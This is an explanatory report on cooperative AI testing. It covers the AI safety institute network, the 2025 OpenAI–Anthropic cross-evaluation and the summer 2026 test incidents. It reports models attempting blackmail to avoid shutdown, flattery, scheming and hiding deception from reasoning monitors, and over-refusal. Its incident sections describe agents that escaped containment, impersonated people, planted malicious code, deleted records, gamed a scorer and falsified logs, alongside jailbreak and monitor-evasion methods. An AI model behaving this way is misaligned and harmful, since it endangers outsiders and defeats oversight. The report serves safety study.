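Both groups of people thought Model A was much safer than Model B, but the judge model rated Model B slightly safer. A government that relied on the judge model would therefore have picked the model that both groups thought was less safe.

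Random variation in the models' answers cannot explain these gaps, because everyone marked the same records. The markers more likely disagreed about what counts as a pass. Australia's testers attributed Model B's low score mainly to failures with the tools, where the agent stopped partway or never finished the job. The network's rules treat that as a fail, but a lenient marker could call it safe because an agent that stops partway may not have leaked anything.

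Judging some of the tasks was also a matter of opinion. One example in the report is whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Careful people could disagree about this, as could countries with different ideas about privacy. With only 25 tasks, each changed verdict moves the score by four points, so the gap between Japan and Australia on Model B equals four tasks.

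Correcting the judge's scores would not be easy. On the 25 leakage tasks with planted instructions, Japan's markers passed Model A 84% of the time and the judge only 28%. The judge passed one model too often on one kind of task and the other model too rarely on another, so the institutes could not simply subtract a fixed amount from its scores.

Even institutes that agreed on every verdict could still get different results for the same model, because they have other choices to make.

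South Korea's institute compared verdicts on 239 pairs of records, each consisting of an English task and its Korean translation. In 50 pairs the model passed only in English, and in nine it passed only in Korean. The pass rate was 47% in English and 30% in Korean. The testers noticed that the models tended to ask for confirmation in English but to go straight ahead in Korean. An institute that tested only in English would have missed this real difference in behaviour. In other languages, the translation itself caused failures. For example, when a Telugu task contained a name in Telugu script, the agent might convert it back into English letters before searching, and the tool would find nothing.

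Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's hardly changed. The report's list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats the error. South Korea varied the temperature for Model A in the fraud and leakage tasks and found no significant effect. Giving every model the same temperature therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a setting that suits one model may handicap another.

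The limit on how much text an agent may produce can also affect results, but doubling it gave Model E almost no extra successes on Cybench. The agent had hit the original limit in about 81% of its failed attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself.

**Attempts allowed.** Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some of its ten attempts but not on others. An institute that credits any puzzle solved at least once would therefore score Model F 57 percentage points higher than an institute that credits only puzzles solved every time. Both scores are useful, because an attacker may need to succeed only once, whereas a company using an agent to check its own defences needs it to work reliably.

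The network could find these differences because its members shared their records and often worked on the same material. When two institutes test a model separately and publish one score each, a reader can hardly tell whether the institutes disagree about the model or about the marking.

### Guidance instead of a fourth exercise

The network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, does not appear to have run another joint exercise since July 2025. Its main product since then has been *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers that the members completed in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The United States is still on the list of members.

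Much of the advice addresses problems that came up in the exercises. Testers should agree on their methods before they start. They should tune their instructions on one set of questions and take the final score from another, and they should check a judge model against human markers. They should also record whether the model's safeguards were on, and keep full logs.

The guide covers only tests that software can mark. It leaves out red teaming and other tests of safeguards, tests of agents, assessments by specialists, studies of how much a model helps a person, and tests of a model's harmful tendencies. Those are most of what AISI does when it tests an unreleased model. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

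### What the members lent one another

The members lent methods, language skills and a lot of staff time. This was probably worthwhile for smaller institutes, because few governments could find fluent markers for ten languages among their own testers, and Singapore did most of the work of running the models.

The institutes lent much less skill in attacking models. Most of the attacks came from public collections, and the institutes gave each model the same fixed prompts. A red team would study how a model had refused and then try a different approach. Kenya's fraud tasks come closest to an exception, because they drew on knowledge of how criminals might cheat people in a particular country.

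The members may not want to lend more than this to such a large group. For the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute argued for sharing as much as possible about tests, except for sensitive material on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for what testers learn about jailbreaks. These exceptions are sensible, but they cover most of what a government red team can offer that a private one can't. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking skills as a pair.

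Openly available models made the exercises far easier to arrange. The institutes did not need a developer's permission, and they could share complete transcripts with one another and publish many of their prompts. A home government cannot easily withhold a model that foreigners have already downloaded. The agent exercise included a closed model, but nothing in the report suggests that its developer gave the testers special access.

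The same convenience left the hardest parts of lending a red team untested. Nobody had to decide which of the ten governments could see an unreleased model, or whether all of them should get the version without safeguards. The testers did not have to finish before a launch date or keep a developer's secrets. They also avoided embarrassing anyone, since the language report does not show which model got which score and the agent report does not name its models. So it is still unclear whether a member of the network would publish bad news about a company from another member's country.

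## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, but each ran its own safety tests on the other's models during part of June and early July 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*. Each company was therefore both lender and host, and nobody acted as referee. Both published their findings on 27 August and, unlike the international network, named the models they had tested.

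### The models and the access

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The two Claude models, o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which can write out their working before they answer. All six were already on sale. Anthropic's testing software worked best with an API that did not support another OpenAI model, o3-pro, so the company left that one out, according to VentureBeat. (An API is the interface through which other software sends requests to a model.)

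OpenAI (2025) accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public API. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models but left the models' trained refusals in place. The testers had black-box access, although OpenAI's could also read the reasoning that the Claude models wrote out. Neither company gave the other unreleased models, weights or training data. AISI had deeper access when it tested Anthropic's safeguards that year.

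Testing only public models made the exercise easier to agree on, but it also meant the results could not delay a launch. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time the reports appeared. All the models are now long out of date, so the scores are mainly useful as evidence of how well rivals can test each other.

### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Anthropic relied heavily on automation, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of the company's report. Agents built on Claude ran thousands of simulated conversations. Another agent investigated each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time. Anthropic also used scenarios that its staff built by hand, in which a model had a motive and an opportunity to do harm.

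The companies' models differed sharply on misuse. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave detailed help to simulated users who wanted to make drugs, develop biological weapons or plan terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Opus 4 was more resistant, though it sometimes complied, and Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* describes both o3 and o4-mini as roughly level with Anthropic's models, which overstates o4-mini's resistance to misuse.

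Anthropic's own Opus 4 did badly on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users. When simulated users had paranoid or delusional beliefs, the models sometimes pushed back at first and then agreed with them. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. Every model also attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down when a scenario offered a clear opportunity and a strong incentive.

Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than Opus 4 on most of what it measured. This is more believable than the reverse would have been, because it favours a competitor. The main complaint about o3 was that it refused requests it should have accepted in about 4% of the extreme test cases, while Sonnet 4 did so in fewer than 1%.

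Anthropic also ran SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can secretly sabotage a task. The Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's, mostly because they were better at long tasks. After allowing for that, Anthropic found o4-mini relatively good at sabotage. OpenAI's report describes a different set of tests, although VentureBeat wrote that both companies had used SHADE-Arena.

### What OpenAI found in Anthropic's models

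OpenAI first tested whether models follow the standing instructions given by a business that builds a product on them, which users should not be able to override. In one test, the instructions contained a password, and testers tried to get the model to reveal it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all earned a perfect score. The Claude models were also the best of the group at following the business's instructions when a user challenged those instructions over several messages.

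The Claude models did less well against jailbreaks. OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions to the models, each in about 20 disguises, for roughly 1,200 attempts per model. All the reasoning models resisted far better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models were most vulnerable when a tester recast a harmful request as a question about history.

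Reasoning did not always help. In another test, the model had to tutor a student in maths without giving away the answer, while the testers made up excuses for why it should. Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin.

The two companies' models behaved very differently when they did not know an answer. OpenAI asked them short factual questions without letting them search the internet. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's nearly always tried. On one set, o3 had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers as the Claude models. At the same ratio, a model that answers every question gives about three times as many right answers, and three times as many wrong ones, as a model that answers 30% of them. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so o3 might suit a student revising for a quiz but probably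 not a doctor checking a dose.

OpenAI also tested for scheming, by which it meant a model doing something it should not and possibly lying about it afterwards. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had helped design 13 scenarios. In one, the model gets an impossible programming task and may falsely report that it has finished. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model. It found the lowest rates of scheming in o3 and Sonnet 4, and noticeably higher rates in o4-mini and in Opus 4 with reasoning turned on.

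When o3 planned to lie, it usually said so plainly in its written reasoning, while Opus 4 tended to avoid any mention of lying even as it misled someone. The scores did not show this difference, which would make Opus 4's deception harder to catch with a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. Some models also wrote that they suspected a test, which casts doubt on good results. Anthropic had found in its own blackmail experiments that Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real.

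### Tests built for someone else's models

Each company used tests that it had developed for its own models. This can distort a comparison in either direction.

| Test | Source of the distortion | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: conflicting instructions | Staff had found the prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models | Helps Claude |
| OpenAI: short factual questions | The authors chose questions that ChatGPT found hard | Helps Claude |
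| OpenAI: scheming | Developers built most scenarios against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models | Helps Claude |
| OpenAI: jailbreaks | The automatic marker misread tactful refusals, which were more common in Claude | Hurts Claude |
| Anthropic: most tests | The text-based set-up did not follow OpenAI's advice for using its models | Hurts OpenAI's reasoning models |
| Anthropic: simulated conversations | Claude models summarised and scored much of the output | Unclear |

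Reusing old attacks can create a large gap between equally safe models. Suppose two models each give in to 10% of all possible attacks, and an attack's success on one doesn't predict its success on the other. If a tester collects attacks that beat the first model and replays them on both, the first will fail every time and the second about 10% of the time. OpenAI's prompts had beaten particular versions of its models, not necessarily the four in this comparison, so the real distortion was surely smaller. Even so, it makes Claude's lead on conflicting instructions weak evidence that Claude was better.

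The scheming results are more informative because the two companies' models performed almost the same. If the scenarios were harder for OpenAI's models, then Claude did only about as well on an easier test.

Marking errors had the opposite effect, making the Claude models look worse than they were. One disguised request in the jailbreak test came from a landlord who wanted polite excuses for turning away families and disabled people. The automatic marker passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which explained how to choose tenants lawfully and told the landlord to treat everyone alike. After checking many such cases by hand, OpenAI concluded that marking errors explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models.

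The scoring rule magnified these errors. OpenAI's main jailbreak score covers only the worst tenth of a model's results. A model that resisted every attack should score 1. If the marker wrongly judged 5% of its answers to be completely harmful, those answers would make up half of the worst tenth, and the score would fall to 0.5.

OpenAI warned readers against sweeping conclusions, saying that it knew its own models better than it knew Claude, that it had made few adjustments to its tests, and that the results did not show how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledged that its scenarios were artificial and that relying on Claude for scoring could have introduced bias. Some of Anthropic's tests also require the tester to write the opening words of the model's answer, which OpenAI's API did not allow outsiders to do.

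### What the companies' own tests had missed

The reports contain little evidence of serious flaws that the developers did not already know about. OpenAI said that Anthropic's results on OpenAI's reasoning models matched its own internal findings, and that it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic identified. OpenAI has an obvious reason to say this, but users had complained about ChatGPT's flattery before the exercise, so at least that problem was already known.

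Anthropic tested some behaviours that OpenAI had not made a priority, such as whether models would report wrongdoing by an organisation they worked for and how they behaved in conversations about spirituality and gratitude. OpenAI valued these tests as a check that its models behaved well in unfamiliar situations.

OpenAI's report gave Anthropic specific issues to investigate. Claude failed a few of the forbidden questions even when they were not disguised, which suggested gaps in its rules. It is unclear how much of this Anthropic already knew.

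The companies may have learned more from the exercise about their tests than about their models. A grader exposed mostly to one company's style of refusal can misjudge another's, and a developer that tests only its own models could easily miss this.

### Terms of use and the cut-off of July 2025

Between the tests and the reports, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude over a separate use of the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model* dates the cutoff to 29 July. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to test GPT-5. Anthropic called this a violation of its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to "build a competing product or service" (quoted from WIRED's report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*).

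OpenAI replied that comparing its models with a competitor's was "industry standard". The American Bazaar reported that the comparisons covered coding, writing and safety, and that Anthropic promised to keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. The cut-off probably had little to do with the joint exercise, because the testing had ended about three weeks earlier and Anthropic went ahead with publication.

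Still, the dispute shows how hard it is to give a rival's testers access for safety work alone. Asking a model about dangerous chemistry tests both whether it will help and how good it is at chemistry, and both results would interest the lender's product team.

The companies' terms also restrict using a model's answers to train a competitor, a practice called distillation. A safety test produces thousands of answers. If OpenAI used Claude's tactful refusals to correct its automatic marker, then trained its own models with that marker, it would be using Claude's output to improve a competing product. Anthropic might well welcome that, because the improvement would be in safety. But terms written for ordinary customers don't clearly allow it, so rivals that want to learn from each other's tests need a separate agreement.

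### Competition law

Rivals that exchange information also have to consider competition law. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The European Union has a similar rule in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Both laws allow some exchanges between competitors, but the danger is that companies will use what they learn to coordinate prices, limit supply or divide up a market.

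The 2025 exercise probably carried little risk of this. The models were public, so each company learned little about the other's plans, and customers could read the results. Testing unreleased models would be riskier because each company would learn what its rival was about to launch and roughly when. An agreement that neither would launch without the other's approval would be even harder to defend, since each could delay a competing product. Companies in other industries often handle sensitive exchanges through a third party that shows each competitor only what it needs to see. A government institute, which has no model of its own to sell, could do this for AI developers.

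Mutual testing could also harm smaller developers. Ehsan (2026) warns in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that two dominant companies could certify each other and so raise the cost of entering the market without making models much safer. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic certified anything in 2025. The concern would become serious if large customers or regulators demanded a rival's approval, because a new company might find nobody willing to test its model.

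### The second exchange that did not happen

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have repeated the exercise in 2026, though they came close, as The Information first reported in September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The two companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year, according to a Chinese summary of the article, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each would have tested the other's commercial models through an API. The draft excluded unreleased models, and both sides promised not to keep the other's data.

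These terms would not have given the testers earlier access than they had in 2025. The promise about data could have made the tests worse if it required each side to delete the models' answers quickly, because OpenAI found its marking errors by going back over the Claude models' answers.

Nobody has publicly explained why the deal failed. Ehsan, who relies on a podcast's summary of the reporting, says the companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons" after reaching the contract stage. The article, which is aimed at investors, suggests two possible obstacles. A rival's testers would learn where a model is weak, and their report would create a legal record. Elon Musk, promoting a similar idea, said that if a company launched a model after testers had warned about it and someone was harmed, "the liability in that case would be enormous".

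The worry about weaknesses is less convincing for a deal limited to commercial models, since each company can already buy access to the other's. The argument about liability is stronger, but a developer's own red team also creates records that a court can order the company to hand over. A rival's report adds evidence that the company doesn't control. That might make the company's lawyers reluctant, but for everyone else it is one of the better reasons to have such tests.

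The idea kept supporters such as Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, who called it "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan. In mid-September OpenAI said that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)), but this work need not include testing one another's models. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead been expanding their work with outside evaluators, according to Huo's NPR report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

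### Lending the tool instead of the people

eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reported that Anthropic expected closely coordinated tests like these to be a small part of its future work. The company preferred to publish its test materials so that anyone could use them.

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free program that automates much of what its testers had done that summer. A person describes a situation to explore, one AI model simulates the users and tools that the model under test responds to, and another model scores the conversation. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists two further releases. Bloom, from December 2025, generates sets of tests for a particular kind of behaviour, and Petri 2.0, from January 2026, added 70 scenarios and made it harder for models to notice they were being tested.

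AISI had started sharing its tools by May 2024, when it published Inspect, its framework for writing and running tests. Inspect handles the routine parts of testing, such as sending tasks to a model, giving it tools and recording and scoring what it does. Petri runs on Inspect. After the 2025 exercise, OpenAI said that more standard test software would make future exchanges easier, and shared software like Inspect addresses that need.

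A published tool avoids many of the problems that arise when rivals test each other's models. A developer can run it on an unreleased model without involving outsiders, and can combine it with access to the model's internals that it would never give a competitor. The developer also doesn't have to negotiate a contract or reveal its launch date to a rival. Smaller developers and academics can use the same tool as the leading companies.

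But the developer then decides which tests to run, how hard to push and what to publish. It can also train its model to do well on the published scenarios. A skilled visitor would notice an odd refusal and try something else. Petri can adapt during a conversation too, but someone still has to decide what is worth exploring. Its scores also depend on the grading model's judgement, which is the problem OpenAI had with its jailbreak test.

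Outsiders can get around the developer's control over publication by running the tools themselves on models that are already on sale. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies of at least 14 models from six developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The studies showed models sabotaging code, helping with fraud and falsifying labels meant for monitoring other AI systems. This testing doesn't require a rival's agreement to a joint exercise, so it can continue when talks break down. But outside testers can't test a new model before its public release, and if a filter blocks a request, they may never learn what the underlying model would have done.

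## The test incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AISI was testing models that had access to the open internet and had the developers' filters turned off when some of the models began acting against people unconnected to the test. Similar incidents came to light that summer at OpenAI and at Irregular, a private firm that tests models for the leading developers.

### Three days in July at AISI

AISI made 122 runs with seven models to compare a new cyber range with an older one. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was used in 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, agents went beyond their task in ten of the runs and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

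Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. The agent invented several identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people. One agent posted messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

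The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public was suspicious of it and opened it only inside a sealed-off environment. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, had stopped them.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and found the GitHub activity. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

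The response to the alert was fast, but the agents had been active for up to three days by then. The alert came from general monitoring of AISI's systems, because AISI had no monitoring for the test itself. If the agent had not happened to use Tor, its activity might have continued until someone read the transcripts.

AISI accepted much of the blame. Open internet access was standard in its cyber tests, as Anthropic noted in its review. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admitted that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake only partly explains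 their behaviour.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to make three changes before restarting them. Testers now have to justify internet access, which used to be the default. Live monitoring can flag or block a model's actions. Test designers have to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task and limit in advance what it could do. AISI made these changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and announced on 1 October that it could resume most testing. At the time, the White House was still asking American developers to withhold new models from AISI.

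### Irregular's open connection

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company reach confidential data. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company, unaware that it matched a real internet domain. They had also mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Most agents stayed inside the simulation, but a few attacked the real site and got into a live database.

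Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a reviewer who read 100 records at random would have less than a 1% chance of seeing one. Irregular also had little time to look for them, since it typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests.

OpenAI disclosed on 4 August that its models had attacked a real site during one of Irregular's tests, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks*. Anthropic had reported three incidents on 30 July and found a fourth in August. All four occurred in tests built by one outside partner. Anthropic did not name the partner in its September assessment, but one of the incidents closely matches Irregular's account. In that incident, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's.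 The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Irregular argued that its incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was poorly protected and the models mistook it for part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic similarly described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, but it withdrew that judgement in September after running experiments on the records.

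The experimenters restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but had assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the experimenters added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

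These results make it hard to blame the testing firm alone. But Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the firm had isolated the tests as intended. The instructions had also told Claude that it had no internet access, which made it harder for Claude to recognise a real system.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident happened in early July, when the company was measuring its own models' hacking skills without a visiting team. It used a benchmark called ExploitGym, whose creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to break into in the way the task demands. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Roughly 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got into its servers.

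The agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never added such a check.

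Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the NCSC, told Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people were lumping together different failures.

| Who ran the test | How agents reached the internet | Known effects on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | AISI allowed it on purpose | Fake identities, harmful messages and malicious code; no resulting harm found |
| Irregular | Staff left the connection open by mistake | Entry into a real organisation's database |
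| OpenAI | Agents found a way out of containment | A break-in at Hugging Face |

Martin thinks the failure they shared was a lack of monitoring. That is slightly unfair to AISI, whose general monitoring caught the problem, but right about the tests themselves.

### What METR could check at OpenAI

Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated on OpenAI's premises. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps in the data that they had pointed out in their drafts. They spent six days there between 29 July and 16 August.

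By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' unedited reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. To test whether the records were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. That makes the report good evidence of what the agents did during the main week of the incident.

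It covers much less of how OpenAI had handled the risk. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, which left out the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. METR also did not examine how training might have produced the behaviour. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and compromised the company's own systems after 13 July. METR could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it, and it could not search OpenAI's systems directly.

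The later compromise also creates a small doubt about the evidence. By 19 July, agents had enough control over the system holding their messages that they could feasibly have deleted or edited them, and OpenAI made METR's copy on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered much, but cannot rule it out. It also found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, though every case it spotted was a small, obvious experiment.

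Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of words that models process), so METR gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the attackers. METR noticed that these readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and it could not rule out deliberate deception. Using another company's model would have avoided the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let confidential transcripts leave its control.

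OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed METR to quote 30 passages of raw reasoning there, compared with over 100 in the private version. METR kept the right to describe the main terms of the arrangement and to say whether important information was missing. It stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admitted that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced its drafting and editing.

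According to The Decoder, METR said before the report appeared that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months. Its later agreement with Anthropic provides for an investigation closer to that. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

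### Who answers for the damage

A contract between a tester and a developer can settle which of them bears a loss, but it can't bind a third party whose records an agent has deleted. That third party could reasonably blame either one, since the tester controls the environment and should know whether it is connected to the internet, and the developer built the model and agreed to remove its filters. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely.

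However, the tests required removing the filters, while the connection was left open by mistake, which suggests that most of the responsibility in Irregular's case should fall on the testing firm. Responsibility is harder to judge when access is deliberate, especially if the developer has approved it. OpenAI now plans to assess outside testers' requests for internet access, which should prevent some accidents but will also make it harder for the company to say that only the tester was responsible.

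A government lender adds another difficulty because countries generally cannot be sued in one another's courts. Someone harmed abroad by a British government test might therefore have to sue in Britain. It would be simpler for outsiders if the lender promised in advance to compensate them and then settled the bill with the developer.

Martin told Scientific American that clearer civil liability and better monitoring might deal with the immediate failures, and he was wary of legislating after every incident. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, warned in the same article that talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind an incident. Courts would presumably look at those decisions first.

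### Who may stop a test

AISI ended its own runs. In OpenAI's case the victim, Hugging Face, had to act, and it reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July. Developers can also withhold their models. *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (The News International, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for about a month, then resumed them with new safeguards. Outside partners must now meet set requirements before running those models without cyber filters.

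Whoever is watching a test should be able to stop it without asking permission, because an agent can do a lot of damage while two organisations look for the right person to call. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, called for real-time oversight and clear plans for responding to surprises.

But it is hard to know when to stop a hacking test because, as Irregular points out, ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what the agent is supposed to do. Reading the agent's reasoning can make detection worse. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the old incidents, the ones that read reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because they relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A sensible stopping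 rule would therefore depend on which systems the agent contacts, regardless of what it writes about them.

A developer with the power to stop dangerous test runs could also use it to stop embarrassing ones. It still seems reasonable to let the developer end any run, provided that the testers keep the records and can report what happened before then.

### Who must be told, and how soon

AISI published its report a week after the alert. Before publishing, it told GitHub what had happened, worked with GitHub to notify the users AISI's agents had approached, and contacted other affected parties. This is the right order, because people who have received a harmful file need to know sooner than the public does.

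Other developers may need a warning too. Several of Irregular's customers had used the same faulty test, so a problem one found was likely to affect the rest. Irregular published its account only after the relevant customers had made their own disclosures. That was considerate, but developers should not have to wait for a public announcement to get a private warning. Irregular also recommends that organisations agree in advance how to share transcripts after an incident.

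A deadline that starts on discovery does little good if nobody looks for incidents. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, while gathering records for METR. The company's first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the relevant set. A wider search of 481 million found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic says its analysis of the first incidents was limited because it wanted to disclose them quickly, and that this led it to make overconfident claims about what Claude had believed. An early notice can avoid this by reporting what the agent did and whom it affected, and leaving its motives for later.

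### Testing without the internet

Irregular argues that a hacking test is less realistic without the internet. How much less depends on what the agents need the internet for. AISI had opened the connection partly so that agents could download tools, and it could supply many of those in advance or through a short list of approved sites. It is harder to replace the internet for looking up an unfamiliar system or finding out who runs it.

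Testing models without internet access makes their failures harder to interpret than their successes. OpenAI's two Astra models beat AISI's Zero Energy range without internet access, which was enough to show that they were dangerous. If they had failed, nobody could have told whether they lacked the skill or only needed internet access.

Tests of a model's behaviour suffer more. AISI was able to see an agent deceive strangers because the agent had contact with real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the situation in simulations for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

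The researchers recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. This makes sealed-off tests more useful, but it may judge a model too harshly if it has correctly recognised a simulation. When Anthropic recreated its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real world.

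Giving agents open internet access again would resolve some of that doubt, but it would put people who never agreed to take part at risk. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Under that rule, testers can still give an agent access to a few approved sites, but they must simulate the people it might try to deceive.

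## Sweden lends a submarine to the US Navy, 2005 to 2007

From June 2005 until the summer of 2007, the Swedish submarine HMS Gotland and its Swedish crew worked out of San Diego, playing the enemy in exercises for the US Pacific Fleet. Sweden was the lender, and the submarine and its crew were the visiting team. The US Navy was the host, because the exercises tested its ability to find submarines. Sweden was not yet in NATO, so it was a friendly country but not a treaty ally.

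### A kind of submarine the Americans did not have

The US Navy had only one submarine without nuclear power, the research boat USS Dolphin, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *An unlikely sparring partner for the U.S. Navy*. Many other navies use diesel-electric submarines, which run on batteries underwater and can be very quiet. American crews used to prepare for deployments by practising against other American ships, which were a poor substitute for a small diesel-electric submarine.

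Ordinary diesel-electric submarines can run on batteries alone for only eight to 24 hours, according to *DESI*, an article about the Diesel Electric Submarine Initiative, the US Navy's programme for borrowing them. They then have to come close to the surface to take in air and run their noisy diesel engines, which recharge the batteries.

The Gotland could put this off for two weeks or more because it carried liquid oxygen, which let its two Stirling engines burn fuel without outside air. These engines burn it steadily outside the cylinders, so they make little noise or vibration. They could drive the submarine at about ten knots while keeping the battery charged. With battery power added, it could reach about 20 knots.

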